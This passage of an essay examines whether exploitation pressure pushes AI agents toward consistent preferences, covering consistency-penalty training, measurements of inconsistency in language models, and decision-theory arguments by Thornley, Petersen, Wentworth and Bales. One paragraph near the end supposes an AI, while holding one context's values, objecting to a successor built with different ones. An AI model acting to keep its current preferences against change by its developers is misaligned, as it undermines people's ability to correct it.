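Suppose now that a model makes the same two purchases in two different roles, one as a buyer for a hospital and the other as a buyer for a school. Each role contains a single purchase, which has nothing to contradict, so the penalty is zero in both. The 12.5 per cent would appear only if we put the two purchases together. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, which makes the full objective

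J(π) − λ·Σ P_c(π_c),

where P_c is the penalty in role c and λ is its weight. Like the original objective, this is a sum of separate terms, and the best behavior in one role still doesn't depend on any other. Training of this kind could produce a model that nobody can exploit within a role but whose exchange rates differ from role to role. Its preferences would be compartmentalized in exactly the sense that the argument from exploitability is supposed to rule out.

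Two parts of Andrews's proposal would link a model's answers more widely. Andrews would count contradictions between answers to different wordings of the same problem, and suggests that a second model could act as an adversary during training by searching for problems on which the first does badly. The second model would put pressure on differences between roles only if it combined answers from them. The developers would first have to decide whether those roles should have the same preferences, since a hospital and a school, for example, may well need different food.

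Andrews is proposing a method and doesn't test it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did train a model with consistency penalties, although theirs measured departures from rules and not an adversary's profit. They taught copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to choose investments by the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation, and a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. One copy had a target of β = 0.0001 and the other a target of β = 0.0045. Suppose that each has to choose between an average return of 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30, and 7 per cent with a standard deviation of 15. By the formula, the first copy values them at 9.9 and 7.0 and takes the riskier one. The second values them at 5.5 and 5.8 and takes the safer one.

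Buchanan and Foster trained a separate copy of the model for each attitude. On choices that had not appeared in training, the copies behaved as if their values of β were about 0.00009 and 0.0046, so developers can train either attitude into a model quite precisely. But a model can read its role in the prompt, and the training objective would not stop a single model from learning to be cautious in one role and bold in another.

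The penalties had mixed effects. Some discouraged the model from changing its choice when two options swapped places or when a clearly worse third option was added. Training with all the penalties raised the score for ignoring the worse option to 0.80, from 0.59 under simpler training towards the same β of 0.0045. But transitivity fell from 0.999 to 0.958, with cycles in five of 120 sets of three investments, even though the objective included a term against cycles. Reducing one kind of inconsistency may therefore make another more likely.

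### What changes with the role or the question

If training already pushed hard towards agreement, models should keep the same preferences when their role or the form of the question changes. Andrews cites work by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but also later tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026), which still found considerable incoherence. Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average score on Afriat's index for consistency was above 0.997 in each area, though the tasks were simple, with only two goods and few budgets. We would also see high scores in all four areas if the model's preferences were compartmentalized.

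Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found that giving a model a persona such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made its choices substantially less consistent by the same standard. Inconsistency within a single persona could expose the model to exploitation without any link to its other roles. This is a different problem from having one consistent set of preferences as an economist and another as a biotechnologist.

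Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a model's valuations stay the same when the question changes form. Six models read a short description of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, and judged offers on that person's behalf. For one kind of question, the models gave the most the person would pay for a single item. For another, they saw two priced offers and gave the amount by which the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

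The answers should be consistent. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $450 for flight A, which costs $300, and up to $500 for flight B, which costs $400. Flight A leaves the person $150 better off and flight B $100, so when the model compares them directly, it should answer that B would have to be $50 cheaper to be as good as A. If it answers instead that B could cost $20 more, its answers to the two kinds of question differ by $70 and favor different flights.

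Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times, each in a fresh prompt, and compared the averages, so random variation between answers can't explain much of the disagreement. They then looked for the single set of values that best fitted all the answers. The table shows the typical error that remained, as a share of the listed prices, and how often, in 48 comparisons, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

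| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Opposite offers favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 2.1% |

For five of the models, no single set of values fitted the answers in any of the nine combinations of domain and description. The same was true for Qwen in four of the nine. The errors for flights and apartments are small enough that trading costs might often protect the person. The hotel errors are much larger, but the hotel questions were designed differently, so the comparison is rough.

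The two forms of question are separate contexts, as choosing and pricing were in the experiments on preference reversals. Booking software could link them if it compared the two flights directly when an airline offered a switch to B, but valued each flight separately when it considered switching back. With the answers in the example, it would pay $10 to move from A to B and then $40 to return, so the traveller would lose $50 and end up with the original flight. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, and Ford and colleagues didn't test whether either kind of answer matched what a real person wanted, or whether people would have been more consistent.

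Before training their copies of Llama, Buchanan and Foster tested twelve existing models on the same kind of investment choice. Cycles were rare, with eleven of the models scoring at least 0.957 for transitivity and Claude 4.5 Haiku scoring 0.857. All twelve preferred an investment with a higher return and less risk. But when both options were the same investment, several models nearly always picked the same label.

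Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster score this as

I = 2/(1 + exp|D|),

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. A score of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means that the odds changed by a factor of three. The average scores ran from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to a change of about a sixth, down to 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4, equivalent to a factor of about 15. Most of these shifts would alter a choice only when the model was already close to indifferent.

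The good results on transitivity depend on correcting for the order in which options are listed. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two results before looking for cycles, which is sensible for finding out what a model prefers. But a trader can choose the order. If a model leans towards whatever comes first, the trader can list B first and charge a small fee to swap A for B, then list A first and charge another fee to swap back. This works only for options the model values almost equally, and only while the fees are smaller than the advantage of being listed first.

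The models also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found models much better at satisfying the axioms when they reasoned for longer. This test therefore probably makes them look easier to exploit than they would be in a real negotiation, where they usually have time to reason.

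## Staying unexploited without agreement

Naif could have avoided a loss by predicting her own choices, and Alice could have avoided one by staying away from the second market. Neither would have had to make her preferences agree, which casts doubt on the argument's last premise, that exploitation will push an agent to do so. How well such remedies work depends on whether the agent's preferences disagree across contexts or the agent doesn't compare the contexts.

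### Gaps between contexts

A manager gets ten hours a month of an assistant's time at work, and would rather have ten hours than nine. The manager also wants six hours of cleaning a month at home, but doesn't rank this against ten or nine hours of the assistant's time. A trader offers to swap the ten hours for the cleaning, and then the cleaning for nine hours. If the manager accepts both offers, the manager loses an hour of the assistant's time and gains nothing in return.

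This is the standard money pump for incomplete preferences. As with the egg and the wedding album, the manager's preferences permit both swaps but don't require either. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes blocking the pump with a rule against choosing any option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, a manager who had swapped the ten hours for the cleaning would refuse to swap the cleaning for nine hours.

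Thornley shows that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down P to choose between Q and R, and the rule then forbids Q because Q is worse than P. This is a problem only if the agent likes R even less than Q. But then R is also worse than P, so the agent would have foreseen that turning down P would lead to something worse, and would have taken P. An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming may find that everything still on offer is worse than something it has refused.

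A commenter found a case that the rule handles badly. Suppose someone turns down £40 in favour of an even chance of £100 or £10, and gets £10. If a trader then offers £39 for the £10, the rule forbids the swap, because £39 is less than the £40 the person turned down. Thornley agreed, and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about the outcome since turning the option down.

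Gustafsson's longer pump, which is meant to force the loss, assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. Once the agent has given up the ten hours, having had them can't make it irrational to swap the cleaning for nine. Since the two swaps together are irrational, Gustafsson concludes that the first was the mistake, and that a rational agent avoids such risks from the start. Thornley answers that this works as a forecast about AI only if capable systems will in fact ignore the options they have passed up, and they have a good reason not to, because remembering those options protects them from exploitation. Another commenter finds the caution implausible, arguing that if you can't rank apples against bananas, a tiny risk of later swapping your apple for a slightly worse banana is no reason to take the good banana now.

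### What the theorems cover

Thornley also checked the theorems that writers on AI cite for the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility or make dominated choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated choices, and the Dutch-book theorems restrict beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. Under this theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to the manager.

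Even an agent with no gaps can avoid dominated choices without maximizing expected utility. *Let’s look for coherence theorems* (2023) describes a game in which a player either refuses to play or names a whole number. The player loses if the number matches a hidden one and wins otherwise. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number the player names might be the hidden one. But suppose that winning is worth w and losing costs l. Naming a number then has a higher expected utility than refusing if its probability of being the hidden one is below

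w/(w + l).

There are infinitely many numbers, so some are always that unlikely. A commenter objects that a player who refuses such a good bet is passing up free money. That seems right, and it suggests that avoiding dominated choices is a low standard. The example also depends on an unlimited choice of numbers, and the essay leaves open whether anything similar can happen in games of bounded length.

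Thornley's critics mostly accept the theorems but think Thornley has drawn the wrong lesson from them. Yudkowsky proposes to swap unranked goods in whichever direction completes a pump, and expects that an agent with no preference between them won't object, but Thornley's rule gives the agent a reason to object. Yudkowsky also points out that an agent can lose by passing up free money as well as by paying money out. Suppose the manager starts with nine hours, and the trader offers to swap the nine hours for the cleaning and then the cleaning for ten hours. A manager who accepts only strict improvements will refuse the first swap and miss the extra hour.

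### How long the gaps last

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid both kinds of loss. The agent considers the plans it could still carry out and keeps those that its preferences allow. Among these, it picks one that wasn't worse than any other such plan at an earlier stage. The manager with nine hours can then stay at nine only if no path leads to ten.

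The proofs cover agents that choose a new plan at every step, agents that work backwards from predictions of their own choices, and agents that choose one plan and stick to it. For agents that keep choosing new plans, Petersen has to assume that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle includes a strict preference. But the agent has to keep the same preferences throughout, so the results apply to an agent that doesn't compare its contexts, but not to one whose ranking changes when it moves between them.

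Charlie Steiner, in a comment on Thornley's essay, suggests that the gaps in an agent's preferences might survive only internally. If the agent always acts consistently with its past choices, it will look to an observer as if it had complete preferences. Thornley partly agrees. A manager who has chosen ten hours of the assistant's time over six hours of cleaning must now refuse to swap the ten hours for five hours of cleaning, but could still accept or refuse seven. After a wide enough variety of choices, the manager would act as if every option had a rank, but that might take a very long time or never happen.

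Petersen gives a limit on how many gaps can be filled when an agent discovers choices it hadn't known about. Choices that involve no new options don't fill any gaps. If there are new options, at least as many options stay unranked against each other as there are groups of options the agent never compares with each other, given transitive preferences and no chance events. An agent with ten contexts, each with its own complete ranking, would always keep at least ten such options, the best from each context. This guarantee is modest because gaps between lesser options may still be filled.

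The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that once Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies that the agent might pick differently if it faced the same choice again. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it sets off towards the hay, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay. How much this matters depends on the length of the plan. If the manager plans a month at a time, one month's choices are a poor guide to the next month's. An agent that made one plan for its whole life would act on a single ranking throughout, though nobody could have predicted which.

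### The case for filling the gaps

Wentworth once thought that an agent with gaps in its preferences needn't lose anything. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that such an agent can usually do better by committing in advance to fill the gaps. They imagine sharing pizzas that they can swap only if both of them agree, and they assign numbers to how much each of them likes three of the toppings.

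| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Both could gain if each gave up some of his vetoes.

Suppose that on 50 evenings David and John have mushroom pizza and could swap it for anchovy, and on 100 others they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they eat 50 mushroom pizzas and 100 anchovy. They then sign a contract in which John gives up his veto and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, they still eat 100 anchovy pizzas, but the other 50 are pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's total rises from 350 to 400, and John's from 200 to 250.

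Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third. Agents would therefore keep filling the gaps in their preferences until those preferences fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell add that someone could make money by arranging these contracts for a share of the gains, so anyone who thinks real markets are full of such gaps should explain why they haven't made money this way.

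They also acknowledge weaknesses. John and David ignore the future when they swap pizzas but think ahead when they sign the contract. That is odd for a person, though it makes sense if a designer or training process sets an agent's preferences before trading starts. If John and David expected different offers, they might not find terms that suited them both. Bargaining could also break down.

The vetoes cause the waste in this example, and an agent could drop them without ranking anchovy first. If it planned all 150 evenings together, it would see that a plan like the contract was better for both parts of it, and Petersen's rule would steer it away from the old arrangement. Still, its choices would look as if it had an exchange rate between John's liking and David's. If we count David's liking twice and John's once, mushroom scores 4, while pepperoni and anchovy both score 7, so the contract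 gives the best possible total. When an agent can randomize, any plan that takes every shared gain gives the best possible total under some set of weights like this. Avoiding waste therefore produces a kind of agreement among the choices it plans together. But many other plans, with different weights, would also have avoided waste, and the agent could choose one of those plans next year.

One of Thornley's critics asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with gaps in its preferences. The suggestions included a system that would need too many resources to compare everything, one that copied the gaps in human values, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. The third would have a gap between whole contexts. It would be safe from many money pumps because it wouldn't trade in unfamiliar situations, but it would also miss every good offer there.

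### When the contexts disagree

An agent whose preferences disagree across contexts is harder to protect from exploitation. The agent that values an X at 3 Y in context A and at 1 Y in context B loses 1.8 Y each time a trader buys its X for 1.1 Y in B and sells it back for 2.9 Y in A. Thornley's rule would stop this too. If the agent began with an X and 20 Y and sold the X, it would refuse to buy it back, because it would end up with an X and only 18.2 Y. But in A it would rather have the X than the 2.9 Y, so refusing means acting against its preferences at that moment, which the manager never has to do.

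The table compares this defence with five others. The agent starts with one X and 20 Y, and the trader keeps offering trades as long as the agent is willing to trade and can pay.

| Defence | Y lost on round trips | Main cost | What the agent needs from the other context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | – | – |
| Refusing round trips | 0 | some purchases it wants | a record of what it had before |
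| Barring transfers | 0 | useful transfers | nothing |
| Separate budgets of 10 Y | 5.4 | money stuck in the wrong place | nothing |
| Foresight | 0 | time spent predicting, and payments to restrain itself | a forecast of its own choices |
| Resolute plan | 0 | acting against its current preferences | the plan |
| Joint evaluation where contexts meet | 0 | time spent comparing combinations | the linked choices |

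Separate budgets limit the loss but don't prevent it. With 10 Y in A, the agent can pay 2.9 Y there only three times, and by then it has received 3.3 Y in B. With a shared budget, the money from B would help pay for more purchases in A, and the trader could complete 11 round trips.

To bar transfers, someone has to tie the goods to a context, for example by printing the holder's name and workplace on a ticket. The trader can carry goods between contexts, so the agent's promise not to move them itself isn't enough. The restriction also blocks transfers that would help the agent. If the coffee drinker from the earlier example had to keep one pod at the office and two at home, the coffee would be worth £5.30 to them instead of £6.50.

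With foresight, the agent knows in B that it would later pay 2.9 Y for an X in A, so it won't sell its X for less than that. But foresight can also make it lose Y. Suppose the agent is in B with 5 Y and no X, and knows that someone in A will offer it an X for 2.9 Y. By its rate in B, that purchase would waste 1.9 Y. It would therefore pay 1 Y for a device that stops it from buying, much as the professor paid the dean $20 to make no more offers. It would end up with 4 Y and no X, when it could have kept all 5 Y by turning down the offer in A.

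A resolute agent keeps the 5 Y because it decides in B not to buy the X and sticks to that decision in A. This means it acts in A on its rate from B. If it had made the plan in A, it would have bought the X. Either way, it uses one rate in both contexts until the plan ends, so a resolute plan prevents the loss partly by imposing agreement about X.

Joint evaluation is also harder here than it was for the coffee drinker, who could already rank different ways of using all three pods. An agent that ranks the same total holdings differently in A and B has no combined ranking. It has to settle on one, for example by valuing an X at 2 Y in both contexts. But it only needs to do this for goods that can move between the contexts. Its preferences about other goods can still differ. Evaluating only the linked choices jointly also saves computation. Ten choices with two options each have 1,024 combinations,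 but if only three of the choices are linked, the agent can compare 8 combinations and make the other seven choices separately. The hard part is finding the links, and a trader could exploit any the agent misses.

### Memory is also a link

An agent that refuses round trips has to remember in one context what it did in another, but this needn't take much memory. Under Thornley's rule, an agent that fully ranks its options within each context and chooses among them one at a time has to remember only the best option it has turned down in each context. If it has to consider combinations of goods from several contexts, it could have to remember many more options.

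A commenter on Thornley's essay argues that the memory needed for any defence of this kind should be counted against it, and that the agent might get better results by using the same resources differently. The agent can also miss opportunities. In the discussion of *Let’s look for coherence theorems*, a commenter imagines someone who turns down a first suitor, then meets only worse ones, refuses them all and never marries. Someone who knew which suitors were coming could have avoided this, but real agents rarely know that. An adversary who knew the rule could make an early offer that the agent was likely to turn down, so that it would have to refuse later ones.

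The more serious difficulty is that an agent's choices are no longer separate if it defends itself by carrying a record from one context to another. The record lets the agent see how its choices combine, which is enough for it to refuse a bad combination, but doesn't give it a reason to want the same things in both contexts.

An agent is therefore most exposed when it pays for everything from one account but forgets each context when it leaves, because a trader can then see a pattern across its choices that the agent can't. If it forgets each context but also keeps separate money for each, nobody can turn its separate choices into a loss from a common fund. If it shares money across contexts and remembers them, it can use any defence in the table.

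Many copies of one language model could be in this position. Suppose a company runs thousands of separate conversations and pays for all their trades. A trader buys an X from a copy in context B and sells it to another copy in context A. Each copy makes only one of the two trades, so neither has a round trip to refuse. If the trader does this with 1,000 pairs of copies, the company loses 1,800 Y. Limiting spending in each conversation doesn't help much if the trader can keep opening new conversations.

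Copies with gaps have the same problem. If they accept swaps between unranked options half the time, a trader who needs two such swaps to turn ten hours of the assistant's time into nine will succeed in a quarter of attempts. Thornley's rule can't stop this, because the second copy doesn't know about the ten hours. The copies could instead accept only swaps for something they strictly prefer to what they hold. That needs no memory, but the same habit made the manager with nine hours miss the chance of ten.

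The copies can still use foresight, because they all run on the same model. A copy in B could work out that another copy would pay 2.9 Y for an X in A, and refuse to sell for less. If that is too unreliable, the company could give every copy the same price list or a shared record of trades. A record would restore the missing memory, but every copy would have to check and update it. A price list is simpler, and it makes the copies agree about X. This is probably the strongest argument for agreement as a remedy, but the list only has to cover what the copies buy and sell from the common account. Their other preferences could still vary from one kind of conversation to another.

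### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

So far, we have assumed that the agent wants to avoid every exploitable pattern. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) doubts that even very capable AI would do so. Bales considers an argument with three premises, which are that agents who violate the axioms of expected utility are exploitable, that AI at least as capable as people won't be exploitable, and that it is informative to know that such an AI maximizes expected utility. Bales rejects all three, the first because there is no true money pump for continuity, and the third because, as Ngo argues, any behavior fits some utility function. Unlike Thornley, however, Bales suspects that an exploitability argument for completeness succeeds.

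Bales's case against the second premise bears most directly on agreement across contexts. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Democracies compete with other states although their preferences change with the governing party. These institutions have survived, so being exploitable must do them little harm or have benefits that make up for it. Their procedures may also protect them. For instance, a board that makes it hard to reopen settled questions is harder to exploit through a cycle of votes.

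Bales argues that immunity to money pumps is less useful than it seems. It helps only if a real adversary could run one, and adversaries can also use fraud, threats or better information, none of which consistent preferences protect against.

Making a system immune to exploitation also has drawbacks. Developers could use the same effort to improve something else, such as the system's understanding of financial markets. Checking a detailed set of preferences for consistency takes a great deal of computation, and more intelligent agents may have more complicated preferences to check. An AI designing its own successor would have another reason to hesitate before making it immune. Suppose the AI prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. To remove the cycle, it might build a successor that prefers P to R. That successor would pay to get P instead of R, which the original AI would see as paying for something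 worse. Similarly, an agent that valued an X at 3 Y in one context might, while in that context, object to a successor that valued it at 2 Y everywhere.

Bales concludes that the costs of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. It is hard to be confident about this without estimates of either, and the balance could change if adversaries learned to find inconsistencies cheaply. But Bales doesn't think exploitation is irrelevant. Three weaker claims survive:

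- An AI might come close to maximizing expected utility, within the limits of what it can compute.
- It might do so only in the situations it is most likely to meet, or those where people are most likely to exploit it.
- The risk of exploitation might make it more consistent than it would otherwise have been, without making it very consistent.

Like Ngo, Bales thinks a useful prediction also requires evidence about what the AI wants. He suggests studying current training methods or asking whether capable systems tend to have simple goals. The second claim fits compartmentalized preferences especially well. An AI that negotiated with suppliers all day could develop consistent prices for everything it bought, while its preferences about how to write a speech or advise a friend stayed as its training had left them.
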